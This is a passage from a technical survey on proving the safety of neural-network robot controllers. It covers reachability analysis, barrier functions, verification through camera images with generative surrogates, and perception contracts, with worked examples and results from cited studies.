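The number of variables does not predict difficulty well. The quadrotor starts with uncertain position and velocity, but its orientation and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The spacecraft has only four variables and linear motion, but it can start anywhere in a square 36 m wide, and the proof has to cover 40 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew until it was useless. For the cart, CORA succeeded only after the team shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of the four variables, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

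For the obstacle problem, CORA verified a network trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than a network of the same size trained on single points.

One benchmark is a version of ACAS X in which neural networks replace the table of scores. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards the altitude of another aircraft about 130 feet below. If the pilot always chooses an acceleration in the middle of the permitted range, CORA proves that no near-collision occurs within ten seconds for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, it finds near-collisions. With the least favourable acceleration, only the descent starting at 19.5 feet per second is safe.

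All these controllers read the exact state. A verifier can include a bounded sensor error by enlarging the set of inputs to the network. If the robot that halves its distance from a line measures that distance with an error of up to 0.1 m, its reachable set shrinks to 0.1 m on each side of the line and stays that size. A controller that uses a filter is harder to verify, because the filter's memory becomes part of the state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) extends this kind of verifier to camera images.

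### A game against the worst disturbance

Set propagation checks a given controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the best possible one by treating control as a game in which the robot tries to stay safe and a disturbance, such as the wind, tries to make it fail. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe region, with a negative sign inside it. The value of the game over $k+1$ steps is

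$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_k\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V_0(x) = l(x),$$

where $u$ is the robot's command, $w$ the disturbance and $f(x,u,w)$ the next state. $V_k(x)$ is the smallest distance to the unsafe region during $k$ steps if both sides play perfectly. If it is positive, some controller keeps the robot safe whatever the disturbance does. As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

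For simple systems an engineer can solve the game by hand. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at speed $v$ and brakes at 1 m/s², but a slope can cancel up to 0.2 m/s² of this. At distance $d$ the value is

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.8}.$$

At 1.5 m/s the robot has to begin braking at least 1.41 m from the wall, compared with 1.125 m on level ground.

Most systems have no such formula, so a program computes the value at each point of a grid, and the number of points again grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable and eight bytes per value, four variables take 0.8 gigabytes and six take 8 terabytes.

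A neural network can represent the value function without a grid. Training adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the equation at many sampled states, but this does not bound its error at other states. If the network gives a value of 0.1 where the true value is −0.1, the robot treats that state as safe even though the disturbance can force a collision from it. The network's output therefore needs a separate check before it can support a proof.

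The game also assumes that the controller measures the state exactly. The braking robot can allow for errors by planning for the worst state that fits its readings. With errors of up to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, it must begin braking when it measures 1.70 m to the wall instead of 1.41 m. This works because braking is the right action in every possible state. But if a fast robot's readings don't show whether it is slightly left or right of a pillar's centre line, there may be a safe way round in each case but no single command that is safe in both. Solving that problem exactly would require a game played over sets of possible states, and the space of such sets has many more dimensions.

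### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may use up only a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of its value in each step:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k).$$

If every safe state has a command that satisfies this condition, $h$ can shrink towards zero but never become negative. The proof therefore covers all future time without the need to compute a reachable set.

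Suppose a robot measures a distance of 2.0 m to a wall, must keep at least 0.5 m away, and may use up 20% of its remaining margin in each step of 0.1 s. With an exact sensor, the margin is 1.5 m, so the robot may move 0.3 m in the next step, a speed of 3.0 m/s. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.3 m, the wall could be as close as 1.7 m. The margin is then 1.2 m, and the speed limit falls to 2.4 m/s.

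If the sensor always read 0.3 m too far and the robot ignored the error, the robot would creep forward until the reading was 0.5 m and the true distance only 0.2 m. The cautious robot allows for this error and stops approaching at a reading of 0.8 m. If the sensor is right, the robot stays 0.3 m farther from the wall than it needs to.

This example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. With brakes of 1 m/s², it could not stop from 2.4 m/s within 1.2 m, because that distance allows at most 1.55 m/s. No legal command would exist in some states, so the margin alone is not a valid barrier function for such a robot. Subtracting the braking distance repairs it:

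$$h(d,v) = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the braking deceleration. This has the same form as the value of the braking game. An engineer does not need the exact value function, however. Any function that meets the condition gives a proof, although a poor choice rules out many states that are in fact safe.

Finding a valid function is the hard part. If the equations of motion are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial barrier and prove that it meets the condition. Manganaris and colleagues include barrier functions among the certificates that researchers now learn from data. A neural network proposes the function, and a solver then looks for states where the condition fails, which become new training examples. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the learned function is as good a proof as one worked out by hand. The check has to cover the whole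 safe region, so the computation required can again grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Allowing for sensor error

With a sensor error, the robot needs one command that satisfies the condition in every state that fits its measurement. Testing this directly is difficult because there are infinitely many such states. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with a stricter condition that uses only the estimated state $\hat x$:

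$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,\big(a + c\,\lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\alpha\,h(\hat x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, $\epsilon$ bounds the estimation error for the current measurement, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the margin the robot may use per second. The constants $a$ and $c$ limit how much the other terms can change between neighbouring states. Large commands carry a penalty because their effect is less certain.

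In the wall example, $\dot h$ is $-v$, $\alpha$ is 2 per second, $a$ is also 2 and $c$ is 0. The condition becomes $-v - 0.3 \times 2 \ge -2 \times 1.5$, which gives the same limit of 2.4 m/s.

Dean and colleagues also use the formula to derive the largest perception error tolerable in each state, and they recommend collecting more training images where this limit is small.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway that has to keep its pitch angle within limits. When its sensor was off by a constant 0.2, the Segway left the safe region under an ordinary barrier controller but stayed inside it under the robust one. The result was the same when a program trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. But the largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, more than the 0.2 the controller allowed for, so the theorem does not strictly cover that run. They also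 estimated the constants by sampling, but a proof would need guaranteed bounds on them.

A more basic restriction is that each measurement must determine the state uniquely. This rules out the corridor with two identical doors and any robot that has to work out its speed from a single image.

### Barrier functions on beliefs

A robot that combines many readings in a filter can apply a barrier function to its belief. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, use the mean and covariance from an extended Kalman filter. If the robot's distance from the wall has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of being too close must stay below 1%, the barrier function is

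$$h(\mu,\sigma) = \mu - 0.5 - 2.33\,\sigma.$$

A standard deviation of 0.13 m reduces the margin by as much as a fixed error bound of 0.3 m.

Between readings the filter's belief changes predictably, so the usual argument shows that $h$ never becomes negative. But a new reading shifts the mean suddenly and can push the belief out of the safe set. In one of Vahs and colleagues' examples, the chance of this is up to 9% per reading. They calculate the extra margin needed to reduce it to any chosen level.

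A quadrotor with 12 state variables has a belief with 90 variables, far too many to cover with a grid. The barrier controller evaluates the condition at the current belief and optimises only the four motor commands, so it never has to search the belief space. In a simulated test, a wheeled robot with a 14-dimensional belief had to pass a round obstacle.

| Method | Collisions in 100 runs | Computing time per command | Average time to goal |
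|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier barrier function for random noise | 3 | 0.8 ms | 4.01 s |
| Planner that looks 40 steps ahead | 3 | 350 ms | 3.35 s |
| Belief barrier, no extra margin | 1 | 0.8 ms | 4.10 s |
| Belief barrier, extra margin | 0 | 1.7 ms | 4.16 s |

A hundred runs are too few to confirm a 1% limit on collisions, since a controller that collides in 2% of runs would still have a 13% chance of completing all hundred without a collision.

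Vahs and colleagues also flew a small quadrotor through a U-shaped corridor, varying the noise and frequency of its position readings. All 20 flights avoided collisions, but flights with a barrier controller that used only the mean did not all do so. In another test the drone could measure only its velocity, a fan blew on it, and a person tried to steer it out of a box. As its position became less certain, the drone kept closer to the middle, and it never left the box.

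The guarantee applies to the filter's belief, so the true probability of a collision may be higher than the filter's estimate for robots with nonlinear motion or sensors.

*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to finite models with hidden state. Its function $B$ uses the opposite sign convention. $B$ must be negative for the initial belief and positive for every belief that gives the unsafe states too much probability, and it must never increase, whatever action the controller takes and whatever it observes. No sequence of observations can then lead to an unsafe belief. The belief update is a ratio of linear functions, so sum-of-squares programming can be used to search for a polynomial $B$. This avoids the undecidable problem of computing the best controller, but the system may still be safe if the search fails.

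The method can also verify one given controller, which is easier than covering every possible action. The amount of computation depends on the number of states, because each state adds a variable. For the 7 × 7 grid, a degree-four polynomial has 292,825 coefficients. The paper's examples are small problems from advertising and teaching, and none involves a robot.

### Planning with learned visual features

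The methods so far either take the estimator as given or assume that one reading determines the state. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) choose the robot's path and its response to camera images together. A pretrained vision network turns each image into a list of features, and a second, trained network compresses these into a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the robot's state. The team then fits an error bound that varies with the state, so it can be small where the view is clear and large where something blocks it.

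The controller follows a planned path and corrects its commands using all past measurements. Each disturbance or measurement error has some effect on every later state. The program optimises these effects directly and adds up their worst cases to get a tube around the path that contains every possible run. In the robot that halves its measured distance from a line, a measurement error of 0.1 m moves the robot by 0.05 m, and the effect then halves at each step. Even if such an error occurs at every step, the effects add up to at most 0.1 m, which agrees with the result from set propagation. Because the width of the tube depends on the error bound along the path, the program can choose a detour through places where the camera measures more accurately.

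Leeman and colleagues compared this method with a planner that chooses its path as if the measurements were perfect, and with one that seeks good views but keeps no safety margin. Each figure comes from 750 simulated runs.

| System | State variables | Camera | Violations, VISION-SLS | Violations, perfect-measurement planner | Violations, no safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | yes | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
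| Quadrotor | 10 | yes | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid doing a backflip | 59 | no | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The method can handle the humanoid, which has far more state variables than any system in the verification competition, because it covers only a tube around one planned movement and approximates the motion inside it with linear equations plus an error bound. A physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, completed three runs in an office using its own camera and stayed within its tube each time.

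The car had violations in 12 of 750 runs, although the theorem allows none. The theorem assumes that the error bound always holds, but the bound comes from data. With 500 calibration points, it held in 99% of 500 test states. If it failed independently with 1% probability at each of the car's 30 steps, about a quarter of all runs would exceed it at least once. The theorem does not cover such runs, although most of them would evidently have no violation.

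### Specifications these methods cannot express

Set propagation suits requirements with time limits. Engineers often write these in signal temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to operators such as "always" and compares measured quantities with thresholds. One competition benchmark requires a pendulum's angle $\theta$ to stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start, or

$$\Box_{[0.5,\,1]}\,(0 \le \theta \le 1).$$

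Set propagation proves a property only for a limited time, unless a later enclosure fits entirely inside an earlier one, so that the same argument can be repeated indefinitely. VISION-SLS also has a fixed time limit, and its plan covers only one region of starting states.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can prove safety without a time limit, as well as reach-avoid properties. In its standard form it cannot express "with probability at least 0.99", because it always assumes the worst-case disturbance. Belief barriers limit a probability at each moment, but not over the whole run.

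Barrier functions prove that a robot stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. In the corridor flights, the drone stopped in front of an obstacle for several seconds before moving slowly round it, and Vahs and colleagues note that such a robot can get stuck. Proving that the robot arrives requires a second function that measures progress towards the goal.

None of these methods directly handles a task such as returning to two offices forever. An engineer can split it into reach-avoid tasks, one for each trip, and prove each one separately. Together, the proofs cover the whole task only if the next trip can safely begin from every state in which the previous one can end.

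## Can a proof follow a camera image through a neural network?

A verifier computes bounds on a neural network's output from bounds on its input. This works when the input is a distance or a speed, because an engineer can state which values are possible. A camera image is also a list of numbers, but no formula gives the images a camera can deliver from a given position, because they also depend on the light, the weather, the look of the road and whatever else is in view. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a network that should recognise every image of a car 5 m ahead. To prove that it does, an engineer would first have to define that set of images in pixels.

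Many proofs about vision networks start from a single photograph. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) proves that a network that locates points on a parked aircraft keeps its combined errors within a set limit for one image, several altered copies and every blend of these. Such a proof does not cover the image the same camera would take after moving a metre, so it cannot show where a robot ends up.

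Dividing the space of images into cells does not help. Even a grey image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 dimensions, so splitting each pixel's range in two gives 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Hardly any of them contain an image that a camera would ever produce.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a perception surrogate, a generative model that produces the images a camera could deliver in a given state. The surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained together. One generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the second network can hardly tell them apart.

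The generator takes the robot's state and a few extra numbers called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. On a runway, for example, a dash of the centre line may or may not be in view. The generator outputs an image, which the controller takes as input, so an engineer can join the two into one network. In Katz and colleagues' example, the joined network has four inputs (two state variables and two latents) instead of 128 pixels, and existing verifiers can handle it.

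In their example, now a standard benchmark, a Cessna taxis down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A small neural network, a version of TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line in metres and its heading error $\theta$ in degrees. A fixed rule then uses the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ to set the steering angle to $\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$ degrees, so an aircraft 5 m off the line with no heading error steers 3.7 degrees towards the line. The front and back wheels are 5 m apart, so in a short time step of $h$ seconds $p$ changes by $5h\sin\theta$ metres and the heading error changes by $h\tan\phi$ radians.

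The team trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 m of runway. They divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and computed the smallest and largest possible steering angles in each cell across all latent values. For every start within 10 m of the centre line and 10 degrees of the correct heading, they proved that the aircraft is close to the centre line after 16 seconds and stays there. They also proved that it never leaves the runway, except from some starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and the team narrowed the range of the latents from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the range.

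### One step of a proof

The other benchmark, from Cai and colleagues, is an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, and a network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image. A second network combines this estimate with the car's exact speed and outputs a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1, twenty times a second. The car decelerates at $2.53 + 5.40\,u$ m/s². The grid covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s with 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

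One cell covers distances from 30 to 30.6 m and speeds from 10 to 10.3 m/s. The verifier bounds the pixels that the generator can produce for these distances and any latents. It uses these bounds to bound the distance estimate, then uses the estimate and the speed to bound the braking command. If the command is between 0.3 and 0.6, the deceleration is between 4.15 and 5.77 m/s², so after 0.05 s the speed is between 9.71 and 10.09 m/s and the distance is between 29.49 and 30.10 m. The verifier repeats the calculation from these new ranges. The car provably stops in time if the upper bound on its speed reaches zero before the lower bound on the distance does. Otherwise, the proof attempt fails.

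### Why a slower controller was easier to verify

Cai and colleagues identified two reasons why the boxes grow too fast. The original method encloses positions and steering angles separately, which discards the information about which angles go with which positions, and it rounds the result up to whole cells after every step.

To keep positions and angles linked, they verified the equations of motion together with the network, a technique they call composition. To round less often, they joined two or three steps of the whole loop into one large network, which they call unrolling. Starting from one cell in the taxiing benchmark, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and unrolling to 25. The region near the centre line where the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. Composition alone took 51 hours of computing time, and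 unrolling two steps took 3,955.

Because it rounds after every step, the one-step analysis could not verify any cell in the braking benchmark, not even the one where the car is 60 m from the obstacle and almost stationary. If a car at 0.3 m/s brakes at less than 6 m/s², it is still moving 0.05 s later. The analysis then rounds the car's state up to whole cells, which puts the speed back at 0.3 m/s and adds the next cell towards the obstacle. After enough steps, the car reaches the obstacle in the analysis. This stuttering also affects ordinary grids when the time step is short.

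The team verified 384 cells when it unrolled two steps and 2,669 when it unrolled three. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463, which left 3,868 cells (about 38%) undecided. Unrolling more than three steps made the network too large. Running the controller less often reduced the undecided share much more, to 7.4% at 10 commands per second and 3.5% at 5. But the slowest controller, which was the easiest to verify, was also the worst of the three. It collided from 3,617 cells, compared with 3,521 at 10 commands per second and 3,463 for the fastest controller.

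### Removing the latents

The latents of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say how wide their range should be. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed them by using a deterministic world model as the surrogate, which produces exactly one image for each state. They trained it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that most affect the controller's command, which they found by blanking out small patches and measuring how much the command changed. The training also penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the real and generated images.

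On four simulated systems, this surrogate matched the camera better than a GAN did, and the verifier's bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The width of the bounds also depended on the bounding method. In the paper's version of the braking system, the car must not hit the vehicle ahead and must end up within 3.5 m of it. The table shows the width of each method's bounds on the margin by which the car meets this requirement.

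| Method | Average width of the interval | Time per starting box |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each neuron | 1.96 m | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, fast version | 0.62 m | 1.9 s |
| Linear bounds, full version | 0.23 m | 98 s |
| Star sets, a more flexible shape | 0.21 m | 149 s |

Geng and colleagues chose the fast linear bounds because a proof needs thousands of such calculations. They then looked for a better way to split cells that remained undecided. In one of their systems, a cart balances a pole. A single image shows the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, but not how fast either is changing. Velocity does not affect the current image, so the benefit of splitting a cell by velocity appears only in later images. For each variable, the team therefore simulated the whole run from the middle of each half, then split the cell along the variable whose halves led to the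 most different commands. In 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, this left 8.2% of the starting set undecided, compared with 21.9% when they halved every variable. The proof covers 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds of balancing.

A surrogate that produces one image per state leaves out the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify. If its training images show a road only at noon, a proof that relies on the surrogate does not cover the same road at dusk.

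### Latents with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) restores the variation in a form engineers can interpret. In its colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. The distance determines the layout of the scene, and the sun's height then rescales and shifts the values in each channel of the image. A proof over this whole range covers every height of the sun, as far as the model renders them correctly.

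The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about half a minute on images from the driving simulator CARLA. It reproduced unseen images better than a GAN with 3.9 million parameters, scoring 0.82 to the GAN's 0.49 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

The sun's height can change freely from one step to the next, so the proof must also cover cases where the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. This makes the guarantee more conservative than necessary, as it did for the drone whose weight could change between steps.

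The verification procedure starts with methods that need little computation and applies each later method only to the cells that are still unresolved. It begins with 5,000 simulated runs per cell to look for collisions. It then computes forward bounds, tightens them and splits cells into smaller ones, and unrolls several steps for those that remain. Finally, it carries the forward bounds to an intermediate step and computes backwards from a collision to the same step. If the two sets do not overlap, the cell is safe.

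| | Grey images, GAN, earlier method | Grey images, GAN, new procedure | Colour images, world model, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells verified | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a collision | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 (for 10 commands per second) | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure settled every cell of the grey benchmark. Of the 6,536 safe cells, working from both ends decided 3,774, forward bounds decided 2,208, and tightening and splitting decided 551. Unrolling, the main idea of the earlier method, added only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. The difficult cells took most of the time, with the first 80% of the grid needing 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% about 880.

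A cell counts as a collision cell if at least one starting state inside it leads to a collision, so some of these cells also contain safe states. Most of the collisions would happen with any controller. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s² and needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. In nearly a third of the grid, by area, no controller could stop it in time.

On colour images, the procedure decided more than 80% of the cells. Of the 1,825 undecided cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They could not use the colour GAN for comparison because the verification problem did not fit in their GPU's memory. Cai and colleagues had verified most of an easier colour version, with 10 commands per second, in about 3,600 hours, leaving 7.8% undecided.

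The colour result also depends on simplifying the perception network. The benchmark's original network uses attention, the core mechanism of transformers, to compute how much weight each part of the image should give to every other part. Akinwande and colleagues replaced this network with a convolutional one, which slides small filters over the image, and measured how many cells they could verify with each type of network in about 10 GPU-hours.

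| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, similar size | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network was the hardest to verify. All of these results also have a small numerical gap, because the software computes its bounds with ordinary rounded arithmetic. The team does not claim that the proofs hold despite rounding errors.

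### Only two state variables

The braking car has only two state variables, distance and speed, and the controller receives the exact speed. On the grey benchmark, each cell averaged about six minutes of GPU time. At that rate, a proof with four state variables at the same resolution would have 100 million cells and take about ten million GPU-hours. The cart with its pole has four state variables, but its proof starts from a small region and covers less than half a second.

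The controllers in these studies also have no memory, so each command depends only on the latest image (and, for the car, on the speed). A robot needs memory if it has to combine several images to work out where it is, and that memory would add state variables to the proof.

### Modelling the camera with geometry

For some objects, an engineer can calculate the image instead of using a learned model of it. A traffic sign or a runway marking is flat and has a known shape, and optics determines where each corner appears in the image. In a camera with a focal length of 8 mm and pixels 0.015 mm wide, a point 1 m away and 0.1 m to the side of the camera's axis appears 8 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.8 mm from the centre of the sensor, or 53 pixels. At 1.5 m away, it appears 36 pixels from the centre. Luo and Liu cite NNLander-VeriF, a 2022 framework by Santa Cruz and Shoukry for vision-based aircraft landing,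 as an example of verification with such a model of image formation.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use the same principle to obtain a guaranteed bound on a network's error. The network estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a sign. Their geometric model computes the black-and-white image of the sign from any pose. They place a grid over the permitted poses, with steps of $\eta$, and run the network on the image for each grid point. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error they find, the error between grid points is at most

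$$\epsilon + \eta\,(L_c L_n + 1),$$

where $L_c$ limits how fast the image can change with the pose and $L_n$ how fast the network's output can change with the image. For a sign about 40 cm across, seen from 0.35 to 1.5 m away, the grid had 1.58 million poses with steps of 50 mm and 5 degrees. The largest error on the grid was 375 mm. With $L_c = 1$ and $L_n = 0.165$, the bound is 375 + 50 × 1.165 = 434 mm, and the corresponding bound for the orientation is 21.8 degrees.

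Errors are usually much smaller than this bound. In a test on 20,000 poses, the median error was 57 mm and 1.7 degrees. But a safety proof must use the bound, so it would have to enlarge obstacles by 43 cm because of a few bad poses. For a model of runway markings 30 cm long, seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, the bound was 2.03 m and 31.5 degrees, which is too loose for most control tasks.

The sign in this experiment also looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so some orientations are as hard to tell apart as the corridor's two identical doors. The guarantee excludes these orientations, so something else has to ensure that the camera is never in one of them. It also requires the whole sign to be in view and limits the number of wrong pixels. Other objects in the scene are acceptable if a filter can separate them from the sign, but a large object in front of it or a general change in lighting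 can break the assumptions. Within these limits, the guarantee depends on measured quantities such as the focal length and the shape of the sign, rather than on how well a generator learned from examples. But it needs a flat object of known shape, so it does not apply to pedestrians or a cluttered kitchen.

### The policies robots now run

Many recent robots use far larger networks than any of these. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. OpenVLA, a well-known open model of this type, has 7 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the attention network with which Akinwande and colleagues verified 10 cells.

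Size is only part of the difficulty. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, a 2026 paper on tighter bounds for transformers, attributes the extra difficulty to two operations in attention. The first multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If both factors are the same number between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats them as independent must allow anything from −1 to 1. The second operation, softmax, turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If two scores can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the weights separately allows both to be 0.88, which would make their sum 1.76 instead of 1.

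*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) derives the tightest bound on softmax possible when the verifier has only a separate interval for each score. The bound greatly increased the number of cases a verifier could prove, but the tests used small attention models that classify handwritten digits and clothing. Exact methods do not scale to the kind of attention that transformers normally use.

Diffusion policies add another difficulty because they start from random numbers and run a network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time until a usable movement remains. For a single decision, a verifier would have to cover every possible starting noise and chain the bounds through all of these runs, before considering how the robot moves. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (Lauzier, Girard and Ferland, 2025) uses control theory to study a robot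 that acts before the noise removal is complete. It derives a condition for stable motion from how much the human demonstrations vary, but it does not trace a camera image through the network.

In practice, engineers judge these models' actions by executing them. *LEAP* (2026) points out that they therefore discover an invalid action only after it has failed. The word "verifier" can be misleading in this field. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, cites systems such as RoboMonkey, whose verifier is a learned model that ranks candidate actions without proving anything about them.

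Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider such policies far beyond the reach of existing verification tools, so they verify only a small network that acts on a large model's output. The large model processes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, receives this list together with readings from a laser scanner and chooses the action. The requirements refer only to the scanner readings. One example is that the robot must not drive forward when the scanner detects an obstacle close ahead. The proof covers every list the large model could output, so the rule holds even if the model interprets the scene completely wrong.

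For a simulated indoor robot controlled through SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, they certified 91.2% of the small network's possible inputs in 45 minutes. The certificate is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region was wrongly certified. For the remaining inputs, a run-time check replaces unsafe actions. With this check, the simulated robot had no collisions, but its success rate fell from 80% to 68%. They also ran a related policy on a physical robot, which completed 18 collision-free runs with the check but collided in 5 of 18 without it.

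Each of these proofs covers a single decision, not the path that results from many decisions. The proofs also cannot cover requirements that depend on recognising what is in the image. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. A laser scanner cannot identify a glass, so that requirement still depends on the large model, which nobody can yet verify.

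## Can measured perception errors stand in for the camera?

Proofs that trace an image through a network work only for small networks and simple scenes. An engineer can instead run the camera and the network on many labelled examples and record how often, or by how much, the estimates are wrong in each state. A model of these errors then replaces the camera and the network in the proof, so the size of the network no longer matters. But the error figures come from a finite set of examples, so the guarantee holds only if these examples represent the conditions the robot will meet.

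### Perception contracts

A perception contract lists the estimates that the controller can safely receive in each state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Correctness means that the robot stays within a chosen set of safe states whichever permitted estimate the controller receives. Conformance means that the network produces only permitted estimates. Correctness concerns only the controller and the robot's motion, so an engineer can prove it without images, whereas conformance has to be tested.

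If the robot that corrects half of its measured distance from a line is 0.4 m away and only has to stay within 1 m of the line, it can tolerate a measurement error of 1.6 m in either direction. If it must never move farther from the line than it already is, the tolerance shrinks to 0.4 m, and on the line it is zero. A stricter requirement is often easier to use in a proof, but it allows the network less error.

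In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built contracts for a simulated car that keeps to its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn. The car used LaneNet, an existing lane-detection network. For each region of the state space, they fitted a linear function to the network's estimates to capture any systematic bias. An optimiser then found the smallest deviation from this function that could lead to a violation, and the contract permits every smaller deviation. CBMC, a model checker for C programs, can then check the controller's code with the contract in place of the camera.

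To test conformance, they measured how often the network's estimates fell within the contract. The share exceeded 90% in some conditions but was much lower in parts of the state space. They attribute the low shares to a strict requirement like the one in the example. They warn that the share is not the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled states and lighting conditions uniformly and a real car would encounter them in different proportions.

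Contracts can also identify conditions to avoid. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, analysed an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, in models with 6 and 12 state variables. Their algorithm narrows the states and surroundings to those in which the proof holds, and it flagged a low sun as a possible danger.

While the robot is running, the controller has the estimate but not the true state, so it cannot look up the error the contract permits for that state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore maps each estimate to its possible error instead. Miao and colleagues similarly correct a driving system by training a network to return a set of states that could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state.

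Tests in the CARLA simulator covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real perception networks, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 and made the journeys only 2.8% longer on average. It worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, but in only 6 of 15 with another.

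The safety theorem requires the set to always contain the true state. On new test data, the set did so in 91.2% of cases, and the team traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when it did not.

### Turning test results into a model

A contract does not give the probability of an accident if the network sometimes violates it. To compute that, a model checker needs the probabilities of the network's errors. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) took these from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. They used Boeing's version of TaxiNet, the taxiing network, and 11,108 labelled images. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three.

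| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages become the observation probabilities in a finite model. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The network estimates the position correctly with probability 0.842 and the heading with probability 0.675, and the model treats the two as independent. The controller steers straight if both estimates are right, or if two errors cancel, for example when the network places the aircraft too far right and pointing left. Together these cases have a probability of 0.61, so in the model the aircraft turns off course in 39% of such steps.

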